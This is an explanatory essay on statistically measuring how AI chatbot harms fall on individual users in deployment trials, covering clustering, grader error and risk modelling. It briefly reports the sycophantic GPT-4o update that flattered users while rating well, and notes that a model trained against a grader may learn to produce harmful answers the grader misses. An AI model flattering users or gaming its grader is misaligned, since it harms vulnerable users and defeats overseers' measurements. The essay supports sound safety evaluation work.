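Harms can also cluster within conversations. Once a chatbot has agreed that a user is being followed, it may keep agreeing for the rest of the conversation. Suppose harmful outputs come in runs of ten, and a run starts once in every 10,000 messages. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but only about 9.5% of users who send 1,000 messages are affected, compared with 63% if harmful outputs occurred independently. If the mitigation stops 70% of runs from starting, the risk per user falls by 69%, more than the 59% in the table. If the mitigation instead shortens every run from ten responses to three, the number of harmful outputs falls by 70%, but the number of affected users stays the same.

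Clustering always means that fewer users are affected for a given number of harmful outputs, but it can either raise or lower the relative reduction per user. To predict which, a developer would need to know where the harms cluster and how the mitigation works.

There is some evidence against independence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or important decisions to the chatbot. They grouped the conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and in most groups the problem grew worse as the conversation went on.

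Risk might also build up over months. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports of harm and finds that those affected had used a chatbot for a median of 12 months. It suggests that growing reliance on the chatbot, or weaker safeguards in long conversations, could be responsible. The 12-month median is weak evidence by itself, because many people who came to no harm had presumably used chatbots for just as long.

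### How concentrated are harmful outputs among users?

The most direct data come from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which found 15,555 conversations about health in the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, an AI judge rated 21% to 26% of these conversations as high-risk, meaning that they contained at least one response it considered somewhat unsafe or worse. But 52% to 62% of the users who had discussed health had at least one such conversation.

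These data show risk accumulating over a user's conversations, and high-risk conversations may also cluster among certain users. In Brazil, the median user in this group had seven health conversations, and 22.3% of all health conversations were high-risk. If high-risk conversations were spread at random, a user with seven conversations would have an 83% chance of at least one, but only 58.5% of Brazilian users had one. The same calculation for India gives 62%, compared with an actual 58.3%. The comparison is rough because many users had only one or two conversations, but the actual share is lower than the calculated one in all four countries.

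Risk also depended heavily on what people asked. The judge rated 40% to 48% of conversations about a specific condition and its care as high-risk, but only 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. A mitigation that halved both rates would prevent 20 to 24 high-risk conversations per 100 about a specific condition and 4 to 6 per 100 seeking general information.

The real differences between users may be larger still. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored some of the conversations after giving the judge a profile of the user drawn from their earlier chats. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Fitness advice that seems harmless for most people can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and a judge without that information will underestimate that person's baseline risk.

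These figures come from paid crowdworkers, not a representative sample, and their histories covered up to three years and many versions of ChatGPT. The judge rated the risk in the advice, but nobody checked whether any user came to harm.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern by topic. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for the problems they studied, compared with under 1% of those on software development. A programmer and a person going through a divorce might therefore face very different risks from the same chatbot. But they analyzed single conversations without linking them to users, so they couldn't tell whether a few people had most of the conversations with this potential.

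OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure signs of distress rather than harmful outputs, but they allow a rough check on whether the signs are concentrated among certain users. If the average user sent 21 messages a week (an invented figure) and the signs appeared in messages at random, about 0.21% of users would show them, three times OpenAI's estimate. Any average above seven messages a week would imply some clustering, which is unsurprising because a person in a manic episode is likely to show signs of it more than once.

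Risk accumulates with use, and some people use chatbots far more than others. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analyzes public logs from two free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Among people who used them to generate fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Automatic filters had labeled 35% of those conversations as toxic. This doesn't show that the heaviest users suffered the most harm, because much of the fiction was erotica that users had asked for, and the researchers could only estimate from internet addresses which conversations came from the same user.

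Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and MIT, come closest to measuring concentration per user in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, looking for emotional cues such as seeking support or expressing affection. For most cues, the majority of users showed the cue in less than 1% of their conversations or never. In the top tenth of users, the cues appeared regularly, and for a small number of users they appeared in more than half of all conversations. These results cover emotional cues rather than harmful outputs, and everyone in this group was an unusually heavy user.

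No developer seems to have published the equivalent figure for harm, such as the share of harmful outputs that goes to the most affected 1% of users, so the 53% in the invented platform could be far too high or too low for a real one. Developers probably have the technical means to measure this share. Phang and colleagues linked their classifier results to individual accounts without anyone reading the conversations, and a developer could do the same with a classifier for harmful outputs.

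## How should harm be counted for each user?

To measure how much harm falls on its most affected users, a developer must choose a unit (a message, a conversation or a user), a measure (any harm, the number of harms or their severity) and a time window. It must also decide whether to record bad outputs or injuries to people. Reasonable choices can produce very different figures from the same data.

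### Units, severity and time

The baseline rate of harm can differ tenfold depending on whether it is counted per message or per user. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people chatted with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about health, careers or relationships. Potentially harmful advice appeared in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, but 0.96% of participants would have received at least one such message if a filter had not caught it.

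"The average rate" is ambiguous. Suppose one user sends 910 messages and gets 91 harmful replies, while nine others send ten messages each and get none. Then 9.1% of replies are harmful, the average of the users' own rates is 1%, and 10% of users receive at least one harmful reply. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, point out that averaging users' own rates stops a few very heavy users from dominating the result. That is sensible for the search engine they worked on, but in a safety trial the heavy users may matter most.

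Baseline risk, as defined earlier, counts users who receive at least one harmful output. A user who receives one counts the same as a user who receives fifty, so a developer should also report the average number of harmful outputs per user.

Neither figure separates a mildly bad answer from a dangerous one. *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes* (2026) recommends comparing the arms at each cutpoint of a rating scale, and gives an example in which the median rating stays the same but the share of ratings at 1 or below falls by ten percentage points. A developer could likewise report the share of users who received a response above each severity level. But grading severity is harder than separating safe responses from harmful ones. Luettgau and colleagues' automated grader chose the right level on a five-level scale 70% of the time, while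 a version that only sorted responses into safe and harmful was right 96% of the time, though that easier test left out the middle of the scale.

The time window should start when the developer assigns users to arms and be the same length for everyone. Its length can change the conclusion. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, talking through a personal problem with the chatbot lowered people's well-being at first, but two to three weeks later they were no worse off than people who had chatted about hobbies.

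### Bad outputs and injuries

The number of bad outputs can differ from the number of injuries, because bad advice harms nobody if the user ignores it, and a conversation can leave someone worse off without breaking any policy. About three-quarters of the people in the trial who received personal advice said they had followed it, so people would probably have followed bad advice fairly often too. To count injuries, a developer has to follow up with users, as the trial did with surveys. Most deployment trials will have to settle for bad outputs as a proxy.

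A proxy can be measured precisely and still predict little about the outcome it stands in for. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) looked at 183 changes to news headlines that a website had tested on readers. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. A change's effect on these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in its effect on clicks. This is an extreme case because clarity and clicks are different goals, but compliance with a policy and a user's health are also different goals.

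Simulated users can't easily replace real ones. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found that when a language model answered in place of readers, its raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers. Calibration against human data closed the gap, but they argue that nobody can verify such a calibration for a new kind of change without human outcomes.

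### What the GPT-4o test left out

The A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 are a clear example of a trial that did not measure the harm. According to OpenAI, they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

The update had also added thumbs ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly measured what the model had been trained to increase. People often enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model can get higher ratings while doing more harm.

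OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while before the rollout, and some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the company gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' concerns. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday.

If OpenAI had graded a random sample of responses from each arm for sycophancy, as it later did for GPT-5, it would probably have caught the problem before launch. But no list of outcomes will cover every harm. OpenAI also promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good, which seems right for harms that nobody can measure yet.

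### Why messages from one user are not independent

When a developer randomizes users, the sample size that matters is mainly the number of users, because random assignment balances the arms only by averaging over many separately assigned units. If a trial had one user in each arm and each sent 100,000 messages, the comparison couldn't show whether a difference in harm was due to the safety measure or to differences between the two people.

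A developer could randomize conversations instead of users, but then most users would get both versions of the chatbot. The developer could no longer compare users with the mitigation to users without it, and anything the chatbot remembered from one conversation could affect the next.

If all users send the same number of messages m, the usual formula for independent messages understates the variance of the harm rate by a factor of

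1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes of messages from the same user. It is 0 if harm occurs at random across messages and 1 if each user's messages are either all harmful or all harmless.

In reality some users send far more messages than others. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula that allows for this, and it amounts to a short recipe for each arm:

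1. Divide all harmful messages by all messages to get the rate r.
2. For each user, calculate e = harmful messages − r × messages.
3. Divide the standard deviation of e by (average messages per user × √number of users). The result is the standard error of r.

In their simulation of 1,000 users, the true standard error was 0.0090. The naive formula gave 0.0052, and the delta method gave 0.0091. Economists use cluster-robust standard errors for the same purpose. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (Deng, Lu and Qin, 2021) shows that the two methods agree, so an analyst can use whichever the software offers.

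In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 users with 100 messages each, ten users have a 10% risk per response and the rest have none, so the overall rate is 0.1%. The naive 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08% to 0.12%, but the correct one runs from about 0.04% to 0.16%. If a developer used the naive formula to compare two such groups given the identical product, it would find a "significant" difference more than half the time instead of 5% of the time.

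There are two easy ways to avoid the clustering problem. One is to summarize each user's results as a single number, such as whether they received any harmful output, and use the ordinary formulas. The other is to grade only one response per user. A random sample of 10,000 responses from hundreds of millions of users will include few users more than once, so clustering hardly matters there.

### The trap of counting only sensitive conversations

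Most of the harmful outputs that worry people occur in a small share of conversations. The reductions that OpenAI reported in October 2025 cover only such conversations, so the comparison would not have been reliable even if it had been randomized.

The mitigation may change which conversations become sensitive, because people respond to how a chatbot treats them. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed chatbots, examines whether users re-engage after a refusal and finds a statistically significant link in seven of its comparisons. OpenAI trained the October model to encourage connections with other people when a user seems too attached to ChatGPT. If that works, fewer conversations will be about attachment, and the ones that remain may be the most difficult.

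In the invented example below, each arm has 100,000 users. Conversations about severe distress get a bad response 50% of the time, and those about mild distress 5% of the time. These rates are the same in every row. The mitigation changes only the number of mild conversations.

| | Severe | Mild | Bad responses | Share of sensitive conversations | Per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mitigation | 200 | 800 | 140 | 14% | 140 |
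| With it, if more people open up | 200 | 1,600 | 180 | 10% | 180 |
| With it, if it calms mild distress early | 200 | 400 | 120 | 20% | 120 |

In the second row, the share of sensitive conversations that go badly falls by 29%, although there are 40 more bad responses. In the third, the share rises by 43%, although there are 20 fewer. Dividing the number of bad responses by the number of people in the arm gives the right direction both times, because the mitigation cannot change how many people the developer assigned.

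Statisticians call this mistake conditioning on a post-treatment variable, one that the treatment can affect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that such a comparison generally has no causal meaning unless the variable would take the same value in both arms. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) write that the bias can be of any size and in either direction. They found the mistake in 46.7% of the 75 experimental studies that three leading political science journals had published over three years.

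In a short trial of a minor change, the bias may well be small. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends an easy check, which is to treat the denominator as a separate outcome, here by comparing the number of sensitive conversations per user between the arms. A clear difference rules out the simple comparison. Finding no clear difference is only mildly reassuring, because the mix of conversations could change while the total stays the same.

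It is safer to choose the subgroup from information that predates the trial. A developer could study people who had at least one sensitive conversation in the month before assignment, because the mitigation can't have influenced those conversations. This subgroup would leave out people whose first crisis came during the trial.

### Users who would have triggered the mitigation in either arm

Many mitigations do nothing until an event triggers them, such as a filter detecting a message about suicide. In a trial, the developer can validly limit the analysis to affected users with a triggered analysis, which compares users who triggered the mitigation with users in the control arm who would have triggered it. To identify the second group, the developer runs the detector in both arms but applies the mitigation only in the treatment arm. Deng and Hu call this counterfactual logging.

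The analysis should select users by their first trigger, because the mitigation has done nothing to them before that point and whether they reach it should not depend on the arm. Once the mitigation has acted, it may change what a user writes next, so later triggers may depend on the arm. The analysis should therefore count everything that happens to the selected users after their first trigger, whether or not they trigger the mitigation again.

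*E-TRIALS* (Siedahmed, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a school platform that tests different hints and explanations on students who ask for help with a mathematics problem. The same logic would apply there. A student's first request is a fair basis for selection because it comes before the student sees the hint on trial. The total number of hints requested is not, because the hint on trial could affect it.

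The selection is easy to check. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* advises confirming that the triggered groups have the expected relative sizes and that users who never triggered show no effect. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) tests directly whether assignment changes the chance of triggering and drops the triggered analysis if it does.

A result measured among users who triggered a safety measure applies only to those users. The effect across all users is the absolute reduction in that group multiplied by the group's share of all users. If 2% of users trigger a filter, and the filter cuts their monthly risk from 100 to 50 per 1,000, the overall reduction is 2% of 50, or 1 per 1,000.

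The relative reduction doesn't convert this way. If the other 98% of users have a risk of 2 per 1,000, the overall risk falls from 3.96 to 2.96 per 1,000, a 25% reduction, compared with 50% among triggered users. For measures such as sessions per user, Microsoft suggests approximating the overall relative change by multiplying the relative change among triggered users by the trigger rate. That would give only 1% here, which is too low because the approximation assumes that triggered users start from about the same level as everyone else, and in this example they account for about half of all the harm.

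Averages of users' own rates can also be miscalculated. In an example from Deng and Hu, one user saves 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions, and another saves 20 milliseconds in one of ten. Their average savings per session are 50 and 2 milliseconds, so the average over the two users is 26 milliseconds. A common shortcut multiplies the average saving in triggered sessions (60 milliseconds) by the average share of sessions that triggered (30%), which gives 18 milliseconds.

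Leaving out users whom the mitigation could not have affected makes the estimate more precise, because they add only noise. *Zero to Hero* (2021) reports a roughly twentyfold cut in variance when 5% of users trigger the detector. A developer that did not run the detector in the control arm can still estimate the same quantity, though much less precisely, by dividing the overall absolute effect by the share of users who triggered it in the mitigation arm.

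Triggered analysis suits filters and routing rules. It doesn't help with a newly trained model, because the model may answer every message differently and every user would then count as triggered. Triggered analysis also raises an ethical problem. A developer that runs a crisis detector silently in the control arm records that someone may be in danger but withholds the response it built for them.

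### What an imperfect grader does to the result

Even with the right outcome and the right users, somebody or something has to label the outputs. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of harm is r, the grader flags

Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r) = (Se + Sp − 1) × r + (1 − Sp)

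of all outputs. The first term on the left counts correct flags, and the second counts false alarms.

Suppose a mitigation cuts the true rate from 0.1% to 0.035%, a 65% reduction, and the grader is very good, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. These numbers are invented.

| Per million responses | Without the mitigation | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 1,000 | 350 | 650 (65%) |
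| Harmful and flagged | 900 | 315 | 585 (65%) |
| Harmless but flagged | 999 | 1,000 | −1 |
| All flagged | 1,899 | 1,315 | 584 (31%) |

The measured relative reduction is 31%, less than half the true one, while the absolute reduction shrinks only from 650 to 584 per million, or by about 10%. There are about 1,000 false alarms in each arm. They cancel when we subtract one arm from the other, but when we divide by the control rate they still inflate the denominator. In general,

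measured absolute reduction = (Se + Sp − 1) × true absolute reduction

measured relative reduction = true relative reduction × (Se + Sp − 1) × r₀ ÷ [(Se + Sp − 1) × r₀ + (1 − Sp)]

where r₀ is the true rate without the mitigation. With perfect specificity, the relative reduction would be exactly right however many harmful outputs the grader missed. With a specificity of 99%, which still sounds excellent, it would be about 5% instead of 65%. Schultzberg derives the first equation for AI graders in general, and notes that it applies to live A/B tests as well as offline ones.

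The absolute reduction loses this advantage if the developer grades messages but counts users. A user who receives 1,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If every user receives 1,000 responses, the rates above apply, and both harms and grader errors are independent, the mitigation actually spares 337 in every 1,000 users from any harmful output, but the measured figure is only 119. The measured figure depends on the grader's specificity for a whole user-month, which can be very low even when its specificity per message is very high.

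### Correcting the result with human labels

Since the grader's errors follow a simple equation, an analyst can solve it for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the result, which statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.899 recovers the true 0.1%. The analyst estimates Se and Sp from a sample of outputs that people have also labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both that sample and the trial.

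For rare harms, this interval can be very wide. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless outputs and estimate the specificity at 99.9%. The margin of error is only about 0.06 percentage points, but the harm rate is only 0.1%. Even if the trial were so large that its own random error was negligible, the corrected relative reduction could be anything from about 38% to 100%. The corrected absolute reduction barely changes, because an error in the specificity shifts the corrected rates in both arms by almost the same amount.

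Which outputs people should label therefore depends on what the developer wants to report. In this example, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the best mix for estimating the harm rate is roughly 100 harmless outputs for every harmful one. For estimating the absolute reduction, the best mix is about ten harmful outputs for every harmless one, because the main uncertainty is then how many harms the grader misses. Finding those misses takes a lot of work because they are scattered among a million unflagged responses.

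Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. People label a random sample from one arm, and the analyst calculates the harm rate in it. The analyst then adjusts this rate according to whether the grader flags more or fewer outputs in the whole arm than in the sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the version known as PPI++ as

human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the arm − flagged rate in the sample)

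where the analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor grader gets a λ near zero, which leaves the human labels to carry the estimate.

Fiedler cites simulations in which this method was more precise than Rogan-Gladen, especially with poor graders. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased if the labeled outputs are not typical of the trial, whereas Rogan-Gladen stays valid as long as the grader's accuracy depends only on whether an output is truly harmful. Both points matter for rare harms. A random sample of 10,000 control responses would contain only about ten harmful ones, and using the grader in the example gives a modest gain, equivalent to about 7,000 extra human labels.

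### When accuracy differs between the arms

We have assumed so far that the grader is equally accurate in both arms. A mitigation can easily make this false, because it changes how the chatbot writes. The grader might mark a bad answer as safe because of its new, careful tone. If the developer trained the model against the same grader, the model may have learned to produce the bad answers that the grader misses.

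When harms are rare, a tiny difference in the grader's specificity with and without the mitigation can distort the measured effect. If specificity in the example is 99.9% without the mitigation but 99.85% with it, the measured reduction drops from 31% to about 4%. If it is 99.8% with the mitigation, the mitigation appears to increase harm by 22%. Schultzberg gives an example with common outcomes, where a grader that is three percentage points less sensitive to the new version's good answers turns a true improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. Grading more outputs doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

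Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about things that do not exist, such as invented films, and then used different follow-up prompts. An automatic grader labeled whether each response made an unsupported claim. Its labels matched a reference rater's on 92% of 288 responses, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. In a larger matched sample, one kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the grader's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference rater's, with an interval that included zero.

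This evidence is limited because the reference rater was also an AI model and chance could explain the variation in false alarms. Still, the case shows that grading errors are hard to correct afterwards. For another pair of prompts, Crayton estimated the grader's accuracy separately under each prompt and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

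Reusing one set of human labels for both arms saves money but can be worse than no correction. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where one grader's Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. On these questions, comparing the models with shared calibration gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler advises estimating Se + Sp − 1 for each model and checking that the two values are close before sharing labels.

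Graders can also disagree about many cases. When *RAW* replaced its AI grader with another, the number of conversations counted as refusals in one group fell from 978 to 339.

For rare harms, the most practical remedy is probably to have people review the flagged outputs from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. In the example, that means about 3,200 reviews for a million responses per arm. If the reviewers remove every false alarm, 900 confirmed harms remain without the mitigation and 315 with it, which restores the 65% reduction. By contrast, people would have to label about 190,000 harmless outputs in each arm to measure the difference in specificity to within 0.02 percentage points. Reviewing flags doesn't reveal the harms the grader missed, but those distort the estimate less. If sensitivity were 80% with the mitigation instead of 90%, the confirmed reduction would be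 69%. The reviewers will make mistakes too, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians suggest.

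## How is a user's absolute reduction estimated from their risk?

A trial that counts harm properly still gives only the average effect across users. Splitting users by one characteristic at a time, such as age or subscription, can give conflicting answers for the same user, because each user belongs to several groups. In risk modelling, an analyst instead combines many characteristics into one number, the user's predicted baseline risk, and then estimates how much the mitigation reduces harm at each level of risk.

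*The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) is the main medical guidance on the method. It sets out a 16-expert panel's recommendations, nearly all of which can be applied to a deployment trial.

### Predicting a user's baseline risk

The analyst first chooses characteristics that the developer recorded before assigning users to arms, since the mitigation could have influenced anything recorded later. A characteristic can be useful without causing harm because, as Hoogland and colleagues note, risk models describe associations. For example, if people who chat at 3 a.m. receive more harmful outputs, the hour helps predict risk whatever the reason.

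Suppose a company tests a filter for a month on 400,000 users, half of them in each arm. (This trial, its risk model and its users are all invented.) The model gives each user a score based on the month before the trial:

score = −8 + 0.5 × (hundreds of messages sent, up to 6) + 1.4 if the user discussed mental health + 1.6 if the user received a harmful output

The next formula turns the score into a probability. Here x stands for the user's characteristics, and p₀(x) is the baseline risk of a user who has them:

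p₀(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

This is logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes. The score is the logit of the risk p, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)].

Ana sent 400 messages, discussed mental health and received a harmful output. Her score is −8 + 2 + 1.4 + 1.6 = −3, so her baseline risk is 1 ÷ (1 + 20.1), or 4.7%. Ben sent 40 messages, didn't discuss mental health and didn't receive a harmful output. His score is −7.8, so his baseline risk is about 0.04%.

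### From risk to absolute reduction

The simplest assumption is that the filter multiplies everyone's odds of harm by the same number, called the odds ratio. On the logit scale, that means adding the same number b to everyone's score:

logit p₁(x) = logit p₀(x) + b

absolute reduction = p₀(x) − p₁(x)

Here p₁(x) is the risk with the filter, and b is negative if the filter reduces risk. Suppose the trial gives b = −0.84, an odds ratio of 0.43. Ana's score falls from −3 to −3.84 and her risk from 4.7% to 2.1%. Her estimated reduction is 26 per 1,000, so the filter would prevent harm to about one in 38 users like her. With the same b, Ben's risk falls from 0.41 to 0.18 per 1,000, and his reduction of 0.23 per 1,000 is less than a hundredth of Ana's.

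One reason to hold the odds ratio constant, instead of the relative reduction, is that the resulting risks always stay between 0 and 100%. The two assumptions give different results when harm is common. In an example from Hoogland and colleagues, a b of −1 lowers a 50% risk to 27% and a 27% risk to 12%, which are relative reductions of 46% and 56%. The results are nearly the same for rare harms, as with Ana and Ben, whose relative reductions are 56% and 57%.

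The filter may also be better or worse at protecting high-risk users. To allow for this, the analyst adds an interaction between the mitigation and the risk score:

logit p₁(x) = logit p₀(x) + b + d × (logit p₀(x) − m)

Here m is a reference score at which the effect equals b, and d is the change in the effect for each extra point of score. If d is zero, this is the same as the previous formula. If d is positive, the filter works less well for users at higher risk. With m = −4.5 and d = 0.1, Ana's score falls by 0.69, and her estimated reduction is 23 per 1,000 instead of 26. With d = −0.1, her estimated reduction is 29 per 1,000.

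The analyst estimates d from the trial and tests whether it differs from zero. *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement: explanation and elaboration* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) advises running this test on the continuous score, because comparing separate risk groups usually has less statistical power. It also warns against overinterpreting the result. If d is not significant, a constant odds ratio may be a reasonable approximation, but Ana and Ben still benefit by very different amounts.

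### Reporting the result by risk group

The PATH panel recommends that published trials divide participants into equal-sized groups by predicted risk and report the outcome rates and the absolute and relative reductions for each group. In the invented trial, each risk quarter has 50,000 users in each arm. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Predicted risk | Harmed per 1,000 without filter | With filter | Relative reduction | Fewer harmed per 1,000 |
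|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.50 | 0.24 | 52% (4 to 76) | 0.26 (0.02 to 0.50) |
| Second quarter | 1.00 | 0.44 | 56% (27 to 73) | 0.56 (0.23 to 0.89) |
| Third quarter | 2.50 | 1.04 | 58% (43 to 70) | 1.46 (0.94 to 1.98) |
| Highest quarter | 16.0 | 7.0 | 56% (50 to 61) | 9.0 (7.7 to 10.3) |
| All users | 5.0 | 2.2 | 56% (51 to 61) | 2.8 (2.4 to 3.2) |

The relative reduction hardly varies, while the absolute reduction is about 35 times as large in the highest quarter as in the lowest. For the lowest quarter, the interval for the relative reduction is very wide, from 4% to 76%. But the interval for the absolute reduction nearly rules out a benefit of more than 0.5 per 1,000, which may be all the developer needs to know about those users.

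Group averages are useful for reporting but can be far from an individual user's estimate. Ana belongs to the highest quarter, where the average reduction is 9 per 1,000, but her own estimate is 26. With group averages, two users with almost identical scores on either side of the top boundary would get estimates of 1.5 and 9 per 1,000. Kent and colleagues therefore suggest moving to a continuous formula, like the ones above, before using the results for decisions. They also want trial reports to show how predicted risk is distributed in each arm and to give any important harms of the treatment separately for each risk group. For a filter, those harms would include over-refusal.

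An interval for Ana's own estimate has to allow for uncertainty in the risk model as well as in b and d. The analyst can get one with the bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing a new sample of users from the trial, with replacement, and refitting everything each time. The spread of the resulting estimates for Ana gives the interval.

### Outside data or the trial's own data?

The PATH statement recommends using a good existing risk model, built on other data, when one is available. A model built on the trial's own data can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in those data as well as real ones. Kent and colleagues had already warned in their 2010 proposal that overfitting can exaggerate how much risk varies.

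Unlike most medical researchers, AI developers can fit a risk model to their own users before the trial starts. Every user is on the old version then, so the developer can use each person's behavior in one month to predict harm in the next. The developer can then freeze the model and run the trial. None of the trial's outcomes go into the model, so chance patterns in those outcomes can't distort it.

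An outside model can still predict the wrong level of risk, perhaps because the chatbot or its users have changed. This is easy to miss because a model can rank people well and still be wrong about their risks. Kent and colleagues describe a diabetes trial in which the Framingham model and a model built in the trial gave nearly identical results by quarter of risk, even though the Framingham model's predicted risks fitted the participants poorly. For rare harms, doubling the predicted risk roughly doubles the estimated absolute reduction. The analyst should therefore compare predicted and actual harm in the control arm, and adjust the predicted risks if the two differ.

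If no suitable outside model exists, the panel advises fitting one to both arms together, without including treatment assignment as a variable. Fitting the model to the control arm alone can create false differences in benefit, even though baseline risk is by definition the risk without the mitigation.

To see why, imagine 20 groups, each with 1,000 users in each arm. Everyone's true risk is 1% and the mitigation does nothing, so each group should have about ten harmed users in each arm, give or take a few. An analyst who uses the control arm to pick the five riskiest groups will pick groups whose control users happened to be unlucky. Those groups will average about 14 harmed users in the control arm but only ten in the mitigation arm, so the mitigation will seem to prevent four harms per 1,000 users. In the five "safest" groups, it will seem to cause four per 1,000. If the analyst instead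 ranks the groups on both arms combined, the riskiest five will average about 13 harmed users in each arm, and the false effect will disappear.

Kent and colleagues worry that a milder version of this problem could arise when one arm is much larger than the other, because the model then mostly fits the larger arm. Deployment trials often have such unequal arms, with perhaps 1% of users on the new version. Still, a model fitted to an arm with millions of users picks up few chance patterns, so the resulting error should usually be small.

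Shrinkage also reduces overfitting. Ordinary regression uses the weights that fit the data best. Shrinkage adds a penalty for large weights, which pulls the weights toward zero and each user's predicted risk toward the average. Two common versions, ridge regression and the lasso, treat overlapping predictors differently. If the number of messages and the number of active days are almost equally informative, ridge regression will give both a moderate weight, while the lasso will tend to keep one and drop the other.

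Hoogland and colleagues tested these methods on simulated trials of 400, 1,200 and 3,600 patients. Shrinkage improved the estimates of absolute benefit even in fairly large trials. But in small trials it was not enough to make complicated models perform well, partly because the analyst also has to estimate the strength of the shrinkage penalty from the same limited data.

### Should the relative effect vary with risk?

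An analyst must decide whether to assume a constant odds ratio or let the effect change with risk. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* (Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues, 2023) compared these options on simulated trials, where each patient's true benefit is known. It ran 648 scenarios 500 times each, varying trial size, treatment strength, how well patients' characteristics predicted the outcome, and how the effect changed with risk.

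The standard scenario was a trial with 4,250 patients, about 785 bad outcomes, and a 20% risk without treatment. The table gives the typical error in a patient's estimated absolute benefit, in percentage points.

| True relation between risk and relative effect | Constant odds ratio | Straight-line interaction | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Strong straight-line change | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
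| Strong curved change | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Including an interaction that isn't needed adds half a point of error, while leaving out one that is needed adds between 1.2 and 3.7 points. This is a good reason to include a simple interaction by default. The flexible curve was slightly better than the straight line when the effect rose and then fell with risk, and its advantage was larger in trials of 17,000 patients. Choosing the formula by a statistical criterion worked well in large trials, but in smaller ones it too often led to a constant odds ratio when that was wrong.

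Even the smallest error in the table, 0.9 percentage points, is almost a third of the average benefit in the first row, which is about three points. The simulations also favor risk modelling, because in most scenarios the benefit depended only on baseline risk. When Hoogland and colleagues simulated trials in which other characteristics also changed the effect, risk modelling was not the best method in any setting, though they fitted their risk model on the control arm alone.

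*Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect by risk modeling* (Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren, 2021) reanalyzed data from 30,510 heart attack patients given one of two clot-dissolving drugs. The newer drug lowered the 30-day death rate by 1.0 percentage point on average, but by 0.2 points in the lowest-risk quarter of patients and 2.4 in the highest. When Rekkas and colleagues tried their formulas on the same trial, the one that assumes a constant odds ratio was good enough.

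It was not good enough in an example from Kent and colleagues, a trial that compared early surgery or stenting with a more cautious approach in 1,810 patients with unstable heart disease. The lower-risk half of patients got no benefit from early intervention, while the riskiest eighth benefited greatly. A likely explanation is that the procedure carries some risk for everybody, which cancels the benefit for people who had little to gain.

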